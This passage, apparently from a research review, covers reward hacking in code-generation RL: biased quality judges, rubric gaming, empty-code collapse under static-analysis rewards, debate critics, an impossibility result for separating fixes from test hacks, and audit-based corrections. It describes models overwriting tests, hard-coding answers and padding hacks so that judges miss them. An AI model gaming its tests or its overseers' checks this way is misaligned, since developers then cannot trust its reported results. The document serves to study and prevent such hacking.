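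A quality judge may respond to features that have little to do with quality. Kadam reviews evidence that judges favor longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers written by the same model as the judge. In one of the studies, every judge changed its scores for code after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments, even when the prompt told it to write tests first. In another, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. Judges' agreement with people can be very low. On one benchmark, language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, and an older statistical model did better on Java, at 0.31.

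Kadam points out that readability judges may reward code for being longer, and found no study of code that controls for this. A rise in the judge's score during training could therefore mean that the code became clearer or only that it became longer.

When a fix and a hack tie on the tests, which one a length-biased judge favors depends on what makes a solution long. In the running example, a judge that scores longer code higher favors the fix when there are fewer than eight tests and the lookup hack when there are more than eight. A judge that also reads the reasoning would usually favor the fix, because the fix comes with much more reasoning. Neither preference is likely to last, because the model being trained can pad a hack with comments or unnecessary reasoning and still pass the tests.

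Long responses can also hide hacks from a judge screening for them. In one of the Qwen3-4B runs with screening, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in other runs, just as hacking became common. The judge was much less accurate on long responses. The researchers treat this as suggestive because it happened in a single run.

With little effort, a developer can check for this bias before training by adding uninformative comments to a set of passing programs and seeing whether the judge's scores rise. The set could also include known hacks, with and without tidy names and descriptions, to show how much polish can make up for the lack of a real solution in the judge's scores.

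### Static analysis and empty programs

Static analyzers score code more consistently than language models do, and renaming a variable is less likely to change an analyzer's score. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards, including one from Pylint, a static analyzer for Python. This reward covers problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and unused variables, along with signs of poor style and excessive complexity. It applies only to valid Python programs, because Pylint is unreliable on invalid ones.

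The tidy lookup hack has none of those problems, and it is less complex than the fix. Pylint can catch some cruder hacks, such as a patch that disables a function with an early return and leaves unreachable code after it. But deleting the unreachable code also removes the warning, so the penalty may only teach the model to write neater hacks.

A model rewarded only for code quality may score best by writing no code. Kadam's review describes REAL, a method that trains models with both program-analysis checks and tests. Its developers added the tests because a model rewarded for quality alone wrote empty code or comments, which contain nothing to criticize. The review also mentions deleted code that received a perfect maintainability score, and security fixes that passed an analyzer but did not satisfy human reviewers.

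Awarding the quality score only to programs that pass the tests excludes empty programs, which fail. The RL methods in the review that avoid the collapse all combine quality with correctness in some way. But this gate doesn't distinguish between two programs that both pass, and Kadam notes that a solution written for particular test cases counts as correct under such a reward.

Scores can also improve only because the model has learned to satisfy the analyzer. Kadam reran ten techniques with equal computing budgets and compared them with the simple alternative of sampling several programs and keeping the one that ranks best. Training-based techniques clearly beat this alternative only on the issues that their own analyzers count. A technique that feeds analyzer warnings back to the model also reduced those warnings, but a language-model judge rated its code lower for every model tested. Any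 quality reward therefore needs a second measure that is not used in training.

### Rubrics under training pressure

Research on how models learn to game rubrics comes mostly from outside coding. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to see when a model would find them. They added 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions, with one bias per run.

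The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It began exploiting a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction following, favored words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and exploitation began only at step 478. With only six runs, this pattern is tentative, but it makes sense because training on good answers also reinforces the features that tend to appear in them.

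If the pattern holds for code, the riskiest judge biases are toward things good programmers do anyway, such as writing clear descriptions. The model being trained would learn to do these things from its genuine fixes and could then do them with hacks too.

The hacked models also got worse at their tasks. Training with an unbiased judge raised the health score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a judge that had the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Some of the hacked models hardly declined, though, on a general benchmark that another language model grades. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that this grader shares the preferences the models had learned to satisfy.

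Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges of different strength, leaving each judge's own weaknesses in place. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to apply the rubric. Three frontier models from different companies formed a reference panel. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but the whole panel rejected.

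| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. In about a third of the errors, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when only some were met. This would matter for narrow patches. Suppose a rubric asks whether the Roman numeral program handles 4, 9, 40, 90, 400 and 900. The program without its entries for 500 and 400 gets five of these right, and a judge that checks only a few could give it full credit.

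Even with a stronger judge, answers that did better on the rubric could be worse overall. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewards an answer for containing something and only 8.6% penalizes errors or unwanted content. They suggest that this imbalance caused the decline but haven't tested this by changing the weights.

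Rubrics for code could easily have the same imbalance, because the features of a good patch, such as error handling or a description, are much easier to list in advance than the ways of evading a task. A hack can contain all of the listed features.

### Debate and other replies

Besides using a stronger judge, developers can make the rubric less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. All rollouts on a task are graded with the same reduced rubric, and the selection changes at the next step, so a fixed template is harder to exploit. But when a fix and a hack tie on the tests, and only one criterion covers whether the program does the task, dropping that criterion lets the tidy lookup hack win on style. Developers would do better to always keep that criterion and vary the others.

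Another option is to stop training early, using a signal proposed by Mahmoud and colleagues that needs no outside judge. They generate answers from the model with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability the model assigns to the same answers without the rubric. Under the weak judge, this signal stopped improving at around the time the panel's scores did, while the training reward kept rising. A developer can use it to see when training has stopped helping, but it won't change which of two passing programs scores higher.

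In debate, the judge also sees an argument against each solution. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) The same model wrote each solution as the generator and argued against it as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy.

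Without a critic, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate with a critic kept the judge's performance stable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and did not decline afterward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

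Slower training could account for part of that stability, but it doesn't readily explain the higher peak. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but cut short some useful explanations. Hacking emerged faster with an even weaker judge, but letting the generator reply to the critique offset this. Kenton and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

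Debate may work better for code than for mathematics, because a critic can name an input on which the program fails. For the tidy lookup hack, the critic could suggest 2023, and the training system could run the program and show the judge the crash. For the narrow patch, the critic could suggest 500, and the judge would only have to recognize that the output CCCCC is wrong. Kenton and colleagues did not test this, and their judge assessed whether answers were correct, not how well they were written. A critic arguing about style would give the judge no additional reason to prefer the fix.

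## What the tests cannot reveal, and what audits add

Moya and colleagues, who formalized the tie between fixes and hacks, also studied how the hacked share changes under the pass/fail reward. They proved that no rule that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing fixes. This limits what a secondary term can guarantee, but a term may still work well on a particular task.

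### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues model training as a smooth process in which the model's parameters always move in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. Fixes, hacks and failures each have a gradient of their own, the direction that raises the log-probability of that group fastest. Call these s_fix, s_hack and s_fail. With pass rate p and hacked share q, the log odds of hack to fix change at the rate

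p(1 − p) × [(s_hack − s_fix) · (s_fix − s_fail) + q × |s_hack − s_fix|²]

The dot product of two directions is positive when they point broadly the same way and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. The hacked share grows whenever the sum in brackets is positive.

The first part of the sum, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive when the changes that favor fixes over failures also favor hacks over fixes. For example, a model might learn from its fixes to read the tests closely, and that habit could help its hacks more than its fixes. The second part, "hack bias", is never negative, because training reinforces hacks in proportion to their share of passing solutions. It increases with that share if the gradients stay the same. Negative leakage counteracts hack bias and can outweigh it.

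The simple model from the section on KL penalties has one adjustable score per outcome. In that model, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above half. A language model uses the same parameters for many programs, so its threshold can be much higher or lower than half.

Moya and colleagues simulated shared parameters on an artificial task where they could calculate every probability exactly. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, where q is the starting hacked share. For starting shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, leakage and hack bias summed to −0.6, +0.2 and +1. The share of correct responses rose steadily in the first case, rose and then fell in the second, and fell throughout in the third.

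They then kept the starting share at 30% and changed the leakage by changing only the failing responses. At +1, correctness fell after a brief rise. At −1 it fell later, and at −3 it didn't fall in the range they plotted. The passing solutions alone therefore don't determine which way the share will move, because training also pushes the model away from its failures.

A growing hacked share doesn't always mean fewer fixes. If the pass rate in the running example rose from 25% to 100% while the hacked share rose from 20% to 50%, genuine fixes would still go from 20% of rollouts to 50%. Fixes become rarer only when

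p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

which means that the shift toward hacks removes more fixes than the rising pass rate adds.

### Exchanging the labels

Suppose a developer records every prompt, rollout, test result, probability and gradient, and uses this record to correct the training. The developer wants a guarantee that hacks will become less likely without fixes also becoming less likely.

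The two Roman numeral programs from the first section show why the record isn't enough. Under labeling A, the algorithm is the fix and the table of four answers is the hack; labeling B swaps them. Both programs pass the tests under either labeling, so the first batch of rollouts earns the same rewards and leads to the same update. Given the same random choices, the updated model then writes the same second batch, and so on. The whole record is therefore identical under A and B, and any rule that depends only on the record makes the same corrections under both.

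If those corrections make the table less likely and the algorithm no less likely, they succeed under labeling A, but under labeling B they have removed fixes and kept hacks. No rule can succeed under both. A longer record or a randomized rule doesn't help, because neither depends on which labeling is true.

For the same reason, an alarm based on the record goes off equally often whether or not the passing solutions include hacks. Even a developer who knows that some passing solutions are hacks can't reliably tell which, because any method that guesses a passing solution's label from the record is wrong at least half the time under one of the two labelings.

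Running the same tests more often doesn't average out their errors. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that the test suites used as coding rewards accept the same wrong programs every time.

Such a rule can't even guarantee a lower hacked share under both labelings. If the share is 20% under labeling A, it is 80% under B, so any rule that lowers it under one raises it under the other. The most such a rule can guarantee is to leave the share unchanged, as the best policy under a KL penalty does when fixes and hacks earn equal rewards.

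### Three kinds of regularization

Moya and colleagues apply the result to three penalties that restrain training. A KL penalty does limit how much the probability of hacks can change. If training starts from the reference model and follows the exact gradient,

KL ≤ (1 − starting pass rate) ÷ β

change in the probability of hacks ≤ √(KL ÷ 2)

In the running example, with β = 0.1, the second bound is 1.9, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1. To guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points, β would have to be at least 37.5. The best policy at that β passes 25.5% of the time, compared with 25% before training, so the guarantee prevents nearly all of the learning. The bound also allows the change to go in either direction.

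If the tests accept every response, the gradient is zero however many responses are wrong, so the gradient regularization that Ackermann and colleagues tested does nothing. In a simulation, Moya and colleagues labeled the same training runs in two opposite ways. No recorded update reduced hacks while preserving correct responses under both labelings. Without the penalty, every update did so under the first labeling and none did under the second. With the strongest penalty, none did under the first and fewer than a quarter did under the second.

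The last penalty keeps the relative probability of two passing solutions close to its value in the reference model. If training has made the fix more likely relative to the hack, this penalty undoes the improvement.

### What each term assumes

A program's length, format and probability under the reference model are the same whichever labeling of fixes and hacks is true. The proof therefore still holds when the reward includes a length, KL or format term. Such a term can favor fixes only if the property it measures happens to correlate with correctness. With a penalty on reasoning length, the training record looks the same whether the hacks are the longer or the shorter solutions.

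A judge is exempt from the argument only to the extent that its verdicts correlate with correctness. As with the judge penalties in the previous section, the judge must approve fixes more often than hacks. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for a whole training run, in a model with one good and one bad kind of answer.

The judge's error rates usually change, although the reasoning above treats them as fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong approvals that the model can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. A developer should therefore keep measuring a judge's error rates on the programs that the current model writes.

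The impossibility result also covers only guarantees that hold for every possible labeling, including absurd ones. Under labeling B, a table with four entries counts as a correct converter for all Roman numerals. Anyone who has read the task can reject this labeling, and the proof no longer applies without it. Helff and colleagues used task knowledge this way when they renamed the trains.

A correlation can also be enough in practice. If lookup hacks are longer than fixes on nearly every task, a penalty on code size will probably reduce hacking. But the developer needs outside information to know that the penalty is removing hacks rather than long fixes.

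Knowing how often the tests are wrong is some help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses estimated error rates to correct training updates. In one experiment, a small language model rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which gave an estimate of how often the checker was wrong. But an error rate can't break a tie between passing programs, because a developer who knows that 20% of them are hacks still doesn't know which ones to penalize.

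### Correcting training with audits

An audit determines whether a particular passing solution is correct, for example by running a much larger test suite or having a person read the code. Each result rules out every labeling inconsistent with it.

Moya and colleagues use audits in a method called projected audit correction. It first estimates the direction in which changing the model makes hacks more likely. If it audits a random quarter of the passing solutions, it counts each hack it catches four times so that the estimate is right on average. It then removes the part of this direction that would change the pass rate and moves the model opposite to what remains. Since the correction does not change how fast the pass rate grows, any probability it takes from hacks goes to fixes. Hacks become less likely overall only if the correction is stronger than the reward's push toward them.

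The experiment tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with an artificial task. The model uses a substitution table in the prompt to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a 12-digit answer. The reward depends only on the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten include at least one error, so copying it is a hack that always passes. The results table shows performance on new prompts, averaged over five runs of 20 rounds.

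| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Under ordinary GRPO, the reward approached its maximum while the model nearly stopped doing the task. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers, an average of 72 audits per run, prevented this. The projection didn't improve the final result, though with full auditing it raised correctness sooner (85.0% after five rounds, versus 65.6% without it).

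These results are convincing for this task, but the task is very simple. Hacks already made up 56% of accepted answers before RL, every prompt contained a ready-made hack, and the audits were always correct.

The theory also assumes that the tests never reject a correct answer, but real checkers sometimes do. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found one mathematics checker that gave no verdict on 12.7% of inputs and another that wrongly rejected 4.8%. In coding, some *EvilGenie* problems had tests that reject valid programs. Correctness can then fall even as hacks become rarer, if the model also stops writing correct programs that the tests reject. The impossibility result still holds, because wrongful rejections leave even more labelings to tell apart.

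### Audits in coding RL

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on the LeetCode problems where Qwen3-4B can overwrite its tests and on the arithmetic puzzle from *Countdown-Code*. Each run lasted 40 steps, and about a quarter of rollouts were hacks at the start.

On the puzzle, the original version of Moya and colleagues' method ruined the model within one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimizer. Hacks then rose to 64.8% of rollouts, compared with 15.2% without the projection. They explain that the method still gives hacks the full reward, while the projection stops the correction from directly opposing that reward. The projection looks like a poor choice here, though each figure comes from a single run of an adapted method.

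Their own method changes the rewards. It audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing rollouts, because a hack gets its largest advantage when few others in its group pass. In the LeetCode environment, a passing program received 3.5 and a failing one that compiled received 0.5. A hack caught by an audit received −2.5, so the gap between it and the failing program was 3 points, the same as the gap between failing and passing.

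With an audit budget of a third of the passing rollouts, this cut hacks below 0.2% in all three runs. When the groups came in random order, 36% to 52% of rollouts were still hacks, even though those runs used about twice as many audits. A budget of 20% was also enough, but 10% left hacks at 40% and 45% in two runs.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the order. In single runs that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, hacks ended at 0.04% when a caught hack received −2.5, but at 46% when it received 0.5, the same as a failure. With the 0.5 reward, if every passing rollout in a group is a caught hack, all rewards in the group are equal and the model learns nothing from it. Hacks in unaudited groups are still reinforced.

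A secondary term could change which groups a developer should audit first. Li and colleagues' order puts all-passing groups last, which makes sense when those groups have no effect on training. But under GRPO, adding a length or judge term makes their effect large. No experiment has combined this audit order with a secondary term, so a developer who uses such a term should also audit some all-passing groups.

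Li and colleagues also assume that audits are reliable, and they warn that training would push the model toward any behavior the audits miss. Checking every rollout took few resources in both environments, so they haven't shown how well the method works when audits are imperfect or require more resources.

### Finding which way a term breaks ties

Audits can also show whether a secondary term favors fixes or hacks, without affecting training. A developer could model such an audit on the experiments of Li and colleagues, who started the runs they compared from the same checkpoint, gave them the same prompts at each step, and labeled every rollout for measurement only.

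1. Train one copy of the model with the term and one without it, from the same start and with everything else equal. Repeat this with several random seeds.
2. Sample rollouts from both trained models on the same tasks and keep only those that pass the training tests.
3. Run the kept programs on held-out tests, using a copy of the test system that the programs can't change. Otherwise an override hack could pass these tests too.
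4. Compare the hacked share, and compare code length and reasoning length separately for fixes and hacks.

Someone should also read a sample of the code, because held-out tests are imperfect. It also helps to count attempted hacks. In Li and colleagues' runs with randomly ordered groups, 84% to 95% of late rollouts defined their own tests, but many of those programs were also correct, so they didn't count as hacks.

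*Steering RL Training*, an online account of interventions against reward hacking, includes another useful comparison, a baseline run in an environment without the loophole.

Before the training runs, the developer can do a check that takes less compute. They can sample from the starting model, label the passing rollouts, and calculate the advantages of the hacks with and without the term. Li and colleagues made a similar calculation on about 1,000 prompts, adding up the advantages of all hacks. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of the total correctly predicted whether training would suppress hacking. Its size did not reliably predict which method would work better, so the check can't replace the training runs.

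Here is the full comparison with invented counts for a penalty on reasoning length. Each model makes 16 attempts at 100 tasks.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Passed the training tests | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| Genuine fixes | 800 | 676 |
| Test hacks | 200 | 364 |
| Hacked share | 20% | 35% |
| Average code, fixes | 120 tokens | 118 tokens |
| Average code, hacks | 53 tokens | 32 tokens |
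| Average reasoning, fixes | 1,500 tokens | 1,200 tokens |
| Average reasoning, hacks | 400 tokens | 250 tokens |

The penalty raised the hacked share by 15 percentage points. The pass rate improved slightly, but the model wrote 124 fewer fixes. The hacks' code also became shorter, falling from an average of 53 tokens to 32. With the program sizes in the running example, that means the share of hacks that are lookup hacks fell from 80% to 20%. The penalty would have moved the model toward override hacks, which more training tests wouldn't stop.

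One pair of runs isn't enough to establish this. If two more pairs gave increases of 9 and 18 points, the average would be 14, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 25. That would make the direction of the effect fairly clear but leave its size uncertain. The developer should also compare the shares task by task, as when checking a reference model.

An overall average of reasoning length can be misleading. Across all passing rollouts, the average fell 32%, from 1,280 tokens to about 868. If fixes and hacks had kept their original lengths and only the mix had changed, it would still have fallen to 1,115, so two-fifths of the apparent efficiency gain came from replacing fixes with hacks.
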